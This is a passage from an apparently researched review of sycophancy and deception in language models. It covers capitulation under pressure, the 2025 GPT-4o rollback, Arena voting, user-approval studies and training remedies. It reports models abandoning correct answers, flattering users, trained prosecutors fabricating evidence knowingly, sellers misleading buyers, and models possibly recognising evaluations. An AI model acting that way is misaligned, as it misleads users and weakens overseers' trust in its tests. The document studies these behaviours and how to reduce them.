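De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, found much the same in a comparison of 56 models. On identical questions, pressure toward a wrong answer succeeded 23.3 percent of the time with base models and 16.3 percent with the post-trained versions. The post-trained models resisted more because their preferences between answers were stronger. With that difference adjusted for, pressure moved both kinds of model about equally. Below about 7 billion parameters, however, post-training sometimes made a model considerably easier to sway.

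### Deference in base models

Yao and colleagues found that every base model moved toward whichever option the added sentence named, and moved further for some speakers than for others. To test whether post-training had changed which speakers had more influence, they chose ten comparisons, such as a statement from a professor against one from a stranger who is almost always wrong. Across all model families and datasets, the same sentence had more influence on both the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases.

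Much of this influence comes from mentioning an answer, rather than from the speaker's credibility. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but its effect on the log-odds of B was 50% to 100% of the effect of a professor saying the answer was B. In base models, the opinion of a professor or the user multiplied the odds by only about 2.7 beyond the effect of a mere mention. An unreliable stranger's opinion added almost nothing.

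Post-training raised the effect of a professor's or user's opinion to between two and four units above that of a mention in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama family. The models had already learned the order in pretraining, but post-training made the absolute effect much larger in those three families. Firmness also grew, so the opinion may carry no more weight relative to the model's own preference.

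It is also debatable whether a base model that defers in this way is sycophantic. It is trained to continue text, and in most texts a statement that the answer is B is decent evidence that B comes next. The same deference is a fault in an assistant whose user wants an independent answer.

### Giving way when the user objects

Yao and colleagues also let each model answer first and then replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," which gives no reason and suggests no other answer. For each model, they sorted the correctly answered questions into fifths by firmness to compare models at equal certainty.

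When answers are ranked by firmness and split into fifths, the base models dropped 20 percent or fewer in every fifth, except for Qwen2.5 on its two least firm fifths. They dropped almost none of their firmest answers. The released models dropped more than half of their least firm answers, with Llama-3.1 dropping nearly all of them, and between 6 and 52 percent of their firmest. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped answers more often than its base model did at equal certainty.

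This evidence has gaps. It includes only three base models, because OLMo-2's base model stopped answering with a letter when the conversation continued. Base models also changed their answers more often on one dataset, where each question had only two options.

Models switched answers much more often when an objection named a wrong answer. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12 to 52 percent of the questions they knew when it came with the question, and on 61 to 100 percent when it came as a reply to their answer. OLMo-2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every stage of post-training, and the released Llama-3.1 and Mistral models gave up nearly all of theirs. The Llama-3.1 base model also switched about half the time, so post-training is not the only reason models switch to a named alternative.

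Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence would need more of it to abandon a firm answer. The released Qwen2.5 model did behave like a model weighing evidence. It followed the user on nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest, and it followed the user on those less often than its base model did. Post-training therefore doesn't have to produce compliance.

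The test allowed only a single letter as a reply. An assistant that gives up its answer under this limit might defend it if it could explain itself, and models that reason before answering might do better still.

### What fine-tuning and preference training each added

Supervised fine-tuning, which involves no ratings, was enough to make models give way. Among the Tülu-3 checkpoints, the one trained only with supervised fine-tuning gave way most often to the bare objection, at every level of firmness, and DPO then lowered the rate. In OLMo-2, the rate rose with fine-tuning, DPO, and the final stage in turn.

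*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the later stages with 1,000 easy questions that every model in the study answered correctly. It used 11 objections that named no alternative answer and six that named a wrong one. The table shows how often each checkpoint dropped its correct answer.

| Model and type of objection | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Released model |
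|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, no alternative named | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| OLMo-3, wrong answer named | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Tülu-3, no alternative named | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Tülu-3, wrong answer named | 71.4% | 61.2% | 65.7% |

DPO more than doubled how often OLMo-3 gave way when the objection named no alternative. When the objection named one, the fine-tuned model already gave way almost every time, so DPO could hardly raise the rate. In Tülu-3, DPO lowered both rates. Yao and colleagues also found that DPO lowered Tülu-3's rate for objections that named no alternative, and that it made an OLMo model give way more often. The effect of preference training seems to depend on the preference data.

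Blank and colleagues traced the increase in OLMo-3 to the way its developers built the preference pairs. For about half of the pairs, the developers took the preferred response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family, Qwen3-0.6B. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without having a person or model compare the two. The larger model gave way to 13.6 percent of objections that offered no alternative, compared with 0.6 percent for the smaller one, and DPO on these pairs made OLMo-3 give way more often too.

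Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 38.1 percent. When the researchers swapped the labels to make the tiny model's responses the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. The swap also badly damaged the model's accuracy, so it isn't a workable fix. The tiny model's steadiness may not come from confidence in its answers, since it gave way 59 percent of the time when the objection named a wrong answer.

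The pairs did not reward agreement. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time. Shapira and colleagues' argument requires a reward gap in the opposite direction, yet the model became more sycophantic. An audit that looked only for sycophancy among the preferred responses would have passed this dataset.

### Why the 2026 studies seem to conflict

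Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, concluded that models become susceptible to misleading cues largely through post-training. In OLMo-2, cues overturned 5.3 percent of known answers in the base model and 57.7 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The cues included suggested answers, irrelevant facts, mislabeled examples and invented earlier replies by the assistant.

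Differences in how firmly models hold their answers can't explain why this result conflicts with the other studies. Base models hold their answers less firmly, so they should follow suggestions more often, as Yao and colleagues and De Marez and colleagues found. Gupta and colleagues' counts suggest a different explanation. The next table covers MMLU questions where a wrong answer was suggested. A question is usable if the model answered it correctly without the suggestion and, with the suggestion, either kept its answer or switched to the suggested one.

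| Family | Base model: usable questions | Base model: followed suggestion | Post-trained model: usable questions | Post-trained model: followed suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 159 | 0% | 971 | 27% |
| Gemma-2 | 238 | 3% | 1,064 | 11% |
| Mistral | 105 | 8% | 751 | 33% |
| OLMo-2 | 226 | 11% | 810 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 | 833 | 25% | 1,000 | 12% |

In Yao and colleagues' tests, the Llama-3.1 base model answered 64 percent of MMLU questions correctly, close to the released model's 67 percent. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, it had only a sixth as many usable questions as the released model. Gupta and colleagues gave base and post-trained models identical prompts, and something in those prompts seems to have stopped most base models from answering normally. For example, a model that picked the same letter every time would get some questions right by luck and would never follow a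 suggestion.

The Qwen2.5 base model had nearly as many usable questions as its post-trained version and followed the suggestion twice as often, which matches the pattern in the other two studies. Gupta and colleagues treat it as an exception and note that Qwen's developers used earlier assistants to filter and write some of its pretraining data. They could be right, but the low rates for the other four base models are weak evidence that those models ignore suggestions. Gupta and colleagues also looked for traces of the cues in the base models' internal activity and found a clear one only for the user's suggested answer.

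Yao and colleagues may have misread another result that seems to conflict with their own. They cite *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) as finding that base models abandon correct answers about half the time after a bare challenge. The rates were 40.7 percent for a Gemma-3 model and 51.7 percent for a Llama-3.2 model. But "base" in those results means the model before the researchers altered its internal activity, and they never say that they used models that had only been pretrained. The replies they print, such as "You are correct to question me! My apologies," sound like a trained assistant's. If the models were assistants, the result agrees with Yao and colleagues' own.

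Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, had OLMo-3 write as a sycophantic character and as its opposite, and recorded the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two. Adding that difference to the model's activity while it wrote made its responses more sycophantic. The difference extracted after 0.22 percent of pretraining already had this effect, and it also made the released model more sycophantic.

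This shows that a model can represent sycophancy very early, but not that it is inclined to be sycophantic. The same method found a direction for an evil character just as early, and a model trained on many stories needs some way to represent villains and flatterers. How easily researchers can induce a trait is also separate from how often it appears unprompted. DPO made OLMo-3 harder to steer toward sycophancy, but Blank and colleagues found that DPO made the model give way more often.

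### What approval training can be blamed for

Base models already defer to claims that come with the question, so approval training did not create this tendency. At most, post-training made some models give more weight to the user's opinion. A developer who removed every rating from training would still have a model that leans toward whatever answer the user mentions.

Models learn to give way to objections mainly in post-training, but the evidence that human ratings cause this is weaker than it looks. The habit appears after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. The example answers used in fine-tuning could have carried it over from older assistants that had learned from ratings, though none of these studies tested that. At the preference stage, models wrote the responses for OLMo-3 and Tülu-3, and a GPT model, not a person, made any comparisons of those responses. Results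 from these open models show that preference training can raise or lower capitulation, but they can't establish whether human ratings contribute to it.

The evidence against human approval itself is narrower. People slightly prefer responses that agree with them, even on some claims that don't deserve agreement, and optimizing against a reward model that has learned this preference can make responses more sycophantic. Chatbot Arena votes and Williams and Carroll's simulations suggest that the danger is greatest when the ratings come from the users whose views are at stake, and OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 seemed to confirm this. Training on approval can therefore amplify agreement under certain raters and strong optimization, but it doesn't explain sycophancy as a whole.

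A direct test would start from one fine-tuned checkpoint and train three copies on the same pairs of responses. Users would choose the preferred response in each pair for one copy, strangers for another, and experts who know the right answers for the third. Measuring push and capitulation at equal firmness in each copy would show how much the ratings had trained it to agree.

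## What happened when deployed assistants were tuned to user approval

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Four days later, the company began restoring an earlier version because the new one flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so the mistake reached many more people than any experiment on approval training. But the episode is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would be, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

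### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blamed the failure on too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29. On May 2, it attributed the failure to a combination of changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the assistant's memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

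An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 20 percent of a model's responses are sycophantic before reinforcement learning, and the existing rewards score them 0.5 points below sound ones. At β = 5, training cuts their share to 2 percent. Now suppose two changes each raise the relative score of sycophantic responses by 0.3 points. With either change alone, sycophantic responses still score 0.2 points below sound ones, and their share after training is 8 percent. With both changes, they score 0.1 points above sound ones, and their share is 29 percent. In a case like this, a test after the first change would have shown that sycophancy had quadrupled, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process.

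The new version looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who spend time talking with each new model said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI went with the users' reactions despite the testers' unease.

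Once everyone had the update, the model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) late on Sunday, April 27, and began the rollback on Monday.

Afterward, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let behavior or personality problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. It did not say in either post that it would stop training on thumbs ratings.

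### A message test that measured the wrong thing

OpenAI's A/B test worked much like a campaign's message test. People tried the new version, and the company looked at their ratings, which answers they chose in side-by-side comparisons, and how much they used the assistant. OpenAI then released the version they liked to everyone.

This error differed from the one campaigns face, though. An ad often wins a small test only because of who happened to see it, and a larger test would reveal this. OpenAI's users may really have preferred the new GPT-4o, in which case testing it on ten times as many people would only have made the company more confident in the wrong choice.

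The A/B test was also not an independent check on the training, because thumbs ratings were both part of the reward and one of the test's measures. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should earn more of them whether or not its answers have improved, so a good result could confirm that the training had worked but not that the ratings were a reliable guide to answer quality.

The testers' unease turned out to be better evidence, even though political professionals can barely predict which messages persuade. Those professionals were guessing how other people would react, while OpenAI's testers were judging the responses themselves. Hindsight also makes the testers' judgment look a little better than it was, because some tester probably finds something off about most new models, and OpenAI doesn't report how often such hunches came before a launch that went well.

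Outsiders could check what the model did because users posted many of its replies. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* points to examples collected by Simon Willison and Ethan Mollick, and to a system prompt change that may have contributed. OpenAI's posts don't list such a change among the causes, but they report that new instructions on Sunday night removed much of the harm. The prompt therefore strongly influenced the behavior, whether or not a prompt change started it.

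Only OpenAI has reported the reward weights, the A/B results and the testers' comments. The company had little to gain from admitting that it overruled its own staff, so that admission is credible. It is more tentative about the cause, calling its explanation an "early assessment" and writing that each change "may have played a part". Some retellings omit these qualifications. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on thumbs ratings. To confirm that, OpenAI would have to compare the update with an otherwise identical one trained without the ratings, and neither of its posts includes such a comparison.

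### Votes between two anonymous answers

Companies also compete for approval in public on Arena (known too as Chatbot Arena and LMArena), where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. Arena turns the votes into scores with the same kind of rule that fits a reward model to raters' choices. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 percent of the votes between them. A high rank brings publicity, so the votes can influence which version of a model a company promotes even if nobody trains on them.

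In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, ranked second. Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then corrected himself after noticing that Meta's announcement credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". Meta had released a different version to the public, which later ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

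Arena responded in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". Arena also tightened its policies and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. Meta replied that the model was a version optimized for chat, one of several it was trying out, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The article also notes that Arena's rules did not forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled the model experimental.

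The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the customized version's answers in the published contests were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The two versions could have differed in other ways, so the contests don't prove that style won the votes. A long, cheerful answer also isn't necessarily false or sycophantic. But a company evidently can make a version of its model that does far better with voters than the one it releases.

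In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that private testing was common among large companies. Meta tested 27 unnamed variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. A company could test many variants and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and submits its own models to Arena.

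How much a company gains this way depends on why the variants' scores differ. To measure the effect of luck alone, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions scored 1059 and 1097. The gain looked larger in a simulation, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

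Arena objected that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimated the real gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this gain disappears as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, and that any company may submit as many variants as Arena has room for.

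Arena is mostly right about luck. With margins of error like those of Cohere's copies, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high by luck, which is the difference between winning 50 and 53 percent of votes. New votes would then correct the score, but they would not correct a lead that came from flattery or formatting, because new voters will like those as much as the first voters did.

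Arena wrote in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if private testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is true to the extent that people vote for what is good for them. But in the earlier analysis, Arena voters favored agreement even with invalid claims about morals or relationships, so the variant they like best on such questions could easily be the most sycophantic.

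Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data, increasing Arena's share of it from zero to 70 percent. The win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replied that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show what human voters would prefer. The result still suggests that a model can get much better at pleasing one kind of judge without becoming much more useful in general.

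### How people judge an assistant that takes their side

Experiments can show more directly whether users reward sycophancy, because researchers can change how an assistant responds while keeping everything else the same. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them at fault, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on seven-point scales.

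| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the advice that left them less willing to apologize. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had been criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had been endorsed. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgment just as much. A warm tone also made little difference. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair", and people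 who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and did not include a neutral reply, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show whether endorsement made people more self-righteous or criticism made them more contrite. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral assistant in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with the neutral one did. These outcomes differ from the ones Cheng and colleagues measured, but the findings suggest that criticism accounts for part of the effects in the table.

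The endorsing reply scores higher whichever explanation is right, so the difference hardly matters to someone collecting ratings. It also does well against a neutral reply. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. OpenAI's plan to let users choose among several personalities would let many of them choose a sycophantic one.

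### Whether users tire of it

OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction assumes that people eventually turn against a sycophantic assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a similar assumption. Participants talked with the same kind of assistant in 12 sessions over three weeks about questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. The study had 1,364 people, including a group with no assistant.

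Participants consistently found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to follow its advice. Their sense that it understood them grew over the three weeks. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than the neutral group did (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. That difference is small, and three weeks is short. But a company that averaged users' ratings of the assistant over a longer period would still have rewarded the sycophantic version, and those ratings would not have shown that users were less satisfied with their social lives.

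ChatGPT's users, by contrast, complained within days. One reason may be that the GPT-4o update was conspicuous, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their assistants the same instructions about tone and varied only how they treated the user's views. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire study, people trusted a chatbot less when it struck them as obsequious and more when it seemed excited, while uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. If that holds for ChatGPT, complaints will reveal fawning but not quiet agreement.

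In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) looked for the point at which more sycophancy stops being beneficial. They tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, three with different sets of instructions and one in its default state. Each of 200 people discussed three policy questions with one version. Separately, the researchers tested how often each version still gave the correct answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The ratings below are on five-point scales and are shown relative to the objective version, which was told to put accuracy before agreement.

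| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

A developer following users' ratings would choose the default version over the objective one, but would have no clear reason to choose the strongly sycophantic one over the default. The strongly sycophantic version abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure and earned about the same ratings as the default. But with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a difference of a fifth of a point, and a slight preference is enough to shift a model's behavior under strong optimization.

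The ratings don't show that people like wrong answers, either, because the policy questions had no correct answers and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a different task. The objective version's instructions may also have made it sound colder. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the same four versions, and the final emails were about equally good across versions. A sycophantic assistant may do little harm on a task that easy.

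### Sycophancy in later models

Developers' own tests suggest that newer models are less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version, where lower is better. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports pre-release tests, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but it also mentions "wet blanket" responses, which, as the name suggests, are too discouraging. Penalizing agreement too broadly could produce such responses.

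Independent results are less encouraging, though they cover older or smaller models. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini available in 2025. The models sided with the user in 51 percent of Reddit conflicts where the community had blamed the user. The paper's best-known figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. This figure appears to be the average of a 48-point gap on general advice questions and rates of 51 and 47 percent on two other sets, so it is better read as percentage points than as a relative increase.

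Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini, in its default state, resisted some kinds of sycophancy but not others. The model rarely dropped a correct answer when a user suggested a wrong one or asked if it was sure. But it agreed with users' stated opinions between 72 and 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be neutral. When a user said they really liked a piece of work, its feedback became more positive in 95 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. In about a quarter of 1,591 cases, it told both parties to the same conflict that they weren't at fault. A developer could therefore report excellent results on the factual tests for an assistant that still gives more positive feedback on work its user likes.

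GPT-5.4-mini is a small model that predates GPT-6 Astra, so its results may not hold for OpenAI's current models. Testing those models is becoming harder because they may recognize the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model's awareness of being evaluated as one reason not to treat a lack of observed failures in its alignment evaluations as proof that the model is reliable in other settings. Standard sycophancy questions have been public for years, so they are probably among the easier tests to recognize.

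### Changes that ship together

If GPT-5 is less sycophantic than GPT-4o, the reason may be that OpenAI gave users' ratings less weight, trained directly against sycophancy, rewrote the system prompt or started from a better base model. Every release combines many such changes, and outsiders see only their combined effect. This also makes it hard to explain why the two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness.

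Separating the effects of the three changes OpenAI named in the April update would take eight versions of the model, one for each combination, or sixteen with the system prompt included. Only OpenAI can build them. Training that many models might cost too much, but OpenAI already tests its adjustments one at a time before combining them. Measuring sycophancy in those intermediate versions would show much of what each change contributed.

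Failures are also more visible than successes. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, and outsiders know this one used thumbs ratings because it went wrong. The April 29 post describes such ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, while the May 2 post calls them an additional reward signal in this update. It is unclear from the posts whether earlier updates used them too. If they did so without trouble, the ratings were harmful only at a certain weight or in combination with something else. The case against the ratings is stronger if they were new.

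## Which remedies hold up under training and transfer

Researchers usually test a remedy on the same subject, audience and measure they used to develop it. A developer also needs to know whether the remedy still works after further optimization, on new subjects and with different audiences, especially human ones, and whether it reduces spin as well as false statements.

Results on one subject may not hold for another. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's Llama models before and after ordinary post-training, scoring how far each model misled a simulated listener on a scale of 0 to 1. Post-training cut the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.44 to 0.13 when it gave nutrition advice, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.49 when it tried to interest a buyer in a house.

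Developers can teach a model better habits and leave the reward alone, subtract a penalty from the reward, or change the approval signal itself.

### Teaching better habits

Wei and colleagues, whose simulated prosecutors learned to fabricate evidence, first tried a longer prompt that defined 31 legitimate strategies and 11 forbidden ones. They also trained some models to imitate clean demonstrations before reinforcement learning began. The demonstrations came from one of two teachers, either the untrained prosecutor itself or OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Each teacher prosecuted 200 cases that the researchers had set aside, and an automated judge threw out every game in which the teacher used a forbidden strategy, leaving 614 demonstrations per teacher.

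| Preparation | Fall in forbidden strategies, Qwen3-4B | Fall in forbidden strategies, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance in the prompt | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean games | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | 45.1% | 16.4% |

These gains shrank once the models trained on the juror's belief, and the forbidden strategies soon returned. After 100 steps, the models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini still behaved somewhat better than those without demonstrations. In some games, the models' written reasoning showed that they still knew which strategies the prompt prohibited, but they used them anyway.

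The formula for optimization pressure predicts this. Good demonstrations lower the share of misleading drafts at the start, but misleading drafts still score higher. Suppose they score one point higher and β is 5. If 20 percent of drafts mislead before training, 97 percent will afterward. Halving the starting share to 10 percent reduces the final share only to 94 percent.

### Penalizing forbidden strategies

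Wei and colleagues then changed the reward:

reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of forbidden strategies used

As before, the model that played the juror also counted the strategies. The juror's belief runs from 0 to 1, so a forbidden strategy increases the reward only if it shifts that belief by more than 30 percentage points. The researchers trained these models for 200 steps, twice as many as before.

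| Model and preparation | Change in forbidden strategies per game | Change in the juror's belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, guidance | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, guidance | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's games | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's games | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Demonstrations from the stronger model helped more here than they had alone, probably because they gave the prosecutor honest techniques to use instead. Having a model imitate its own clean games produced about the same result as guidance alone.

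The penalty made the prosecutors less persuasive. Training without it raised the average belief shift by about three-quarters for Qwen3-4B and more than doubled it for Qwen3-8B. But some of the persuasion the penalty removed was unjustified, because the unpenalized prosecutors left the stubborn juror almost certain of guilt on average. An honest prosecutor should win strong cases and lose weak ones, so a fairer measure of the penalty's drawback would be how much persuasion it removed in the strong cases.

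Coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what probability to assign, fell more than distortive ones, such as inventing evidence. A prosecutor can easily drop a line like "I urge you to update your belief", but an invented confession supplies evidence the case lacks. The form of the penalty may also have contributed, because it applies only once per game to each type of strategy. The first fabrication adds a penalty of 0.3 and the next five add nothing. The percentages in the table also count types, so they don't distinguish prosecutors who fabricate once from those who do so six times. Penalizing every fabrication would be an easy change to try.

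The penalty also leaves much spin unpunished. The 31 legitimate strategies include framing, which the researchers define as emphasizing either the positive or the negative side of the information. The prosecutor's prompt even includes an instruction to reveal evidence strategically. The penalty applies to distorting evidence but not to omitting testimony that helps the defendant.

A separate experiment tested whether prosecutors would fabricate less if they were better at recognizing fabrications. During training, the models also judged whether statements about the case were true. The statements included real evidence, fabrications, real evidence with one detail altered, and faithful paraphrases, so that length and style would not give away the answer. The models became nearly perfect at spotting fabrications but used forbidden strategies about as often as before. The penalized models behaved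 better but did not become much better at spotting fabrications.

The penalty's benefits carried over to house selling and nutrition advice, where coercion again fell more than distortion. The benefits also held when DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another developer, played the juror, and the pattern was similar with a larger prosecutor, Qwen3-14B. No human jurors took part. Each setting also had a list of known facts, which makes fabrication much easier to detect than in an argument about housing policy.

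### Penalizing signs of flattery

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, looked for sycophancy inside the reward model. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads another model's internal activity, on about 400 labeled examples. One set of examples treated any agreement with the user as sycophantic, and a probe trained only on those would have penalized agreeing that the Earth is round. The researchers therefore added questions about movie reviews, where agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. They then corrected the reward:

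corrected score = original score − λ × sycophancy score

They set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original score did across a batch of responses.

In a test of the correction, a model commented on 300 poems by users who said they really liked or really disliked them. A fair critic would be equally positive either way. In best-of-N selection with up to 32 candidates, the comments followed the user's opinion more closely as N grew when the original reward model, UltraRM, was used to select them, and less closely when the corrected score was used.

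With a different reward model, Starling-RM, selection reduced this kind of sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest this may be because Starling-RM learned only from model-generated preferences, or because it was too small to learn to favor flattery.

Best-of-N selection is an easy test for a penalty, because it only chooses among responses the model already writes. Reinforcement learning could teach the model new kinds of flattery that the probe doesn't recognize. The probe distinguished sycophantic answers from others on political questions it had not trained on, but the test of the full method covered only comments on poems. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle, and they leave for future work how much the method harms response quality. Outsiders can't apply the method to most commercial assistants, since it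 requires access to the reward model's internal activity.

### Rewarding accurate beliefs

A detector that looks for false statements will miss a true statement that creates a false impression. Abdulhai and colleagues instead measured what the listener ended up believing:

belief misalignment = (distance from the truth after the conversation − distance before) / number of the speaker's messages

Suppose a house has no garage, but the buyer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance it has one. If the seller says the street is perfect for car lovers and the buyer's estimate rises to 80 percent, the estimate's distance from the truth grows by 0.3. If the seller admits there is no garage, the distance falls by about 0.5. Saying nothing leaves it unchanged. Training a seller to reduce this distance therefore gives it a reason to volunteer bad news, which training it only to avoid false statements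 does not.

Belief misalignment also matched human judgment more closely than a count of false statements did. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment and 0.61 with the count.

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the house-selling task in several ways. Task reward in the table measures how well the seller did its job.

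| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's post-trained version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitated filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Rewarded for selling | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Rewarded for selling and for not misleading | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Rewarded only for not misleading | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper's main result, a 77.6 percent reduction in deception, comes from the last row. That seller's reward never set honesty against making a sale, so the result doesn't show whether the remedy holds up under pressure to persuade. The seller with both rewards comes closer to testing this, but it was trained with a different algorithm, and its reward for selling created little pressure in practice. Even the seller rewarded only for selling ended up worse at selling than Meta's version.

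The researchers report no significant loss of performance for the most honest seller, but its task reward was about a quarter lower. Honesty may not have caused the drop, because the seller trained only to sell lost just as much. Imitation gave the better trade-off, halving belief misalignment with almost no loss of performance. The results for the prosecutors suggest that this gain would fade if the seller were then trained on sales alone.

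Belief misalignment was both the reward and the measure of success, and the listener was a language model. A seller that learned to make this listener report accurate beliefs would score very well, even if it left a human buyer confused.

### Rating advice after its consequences

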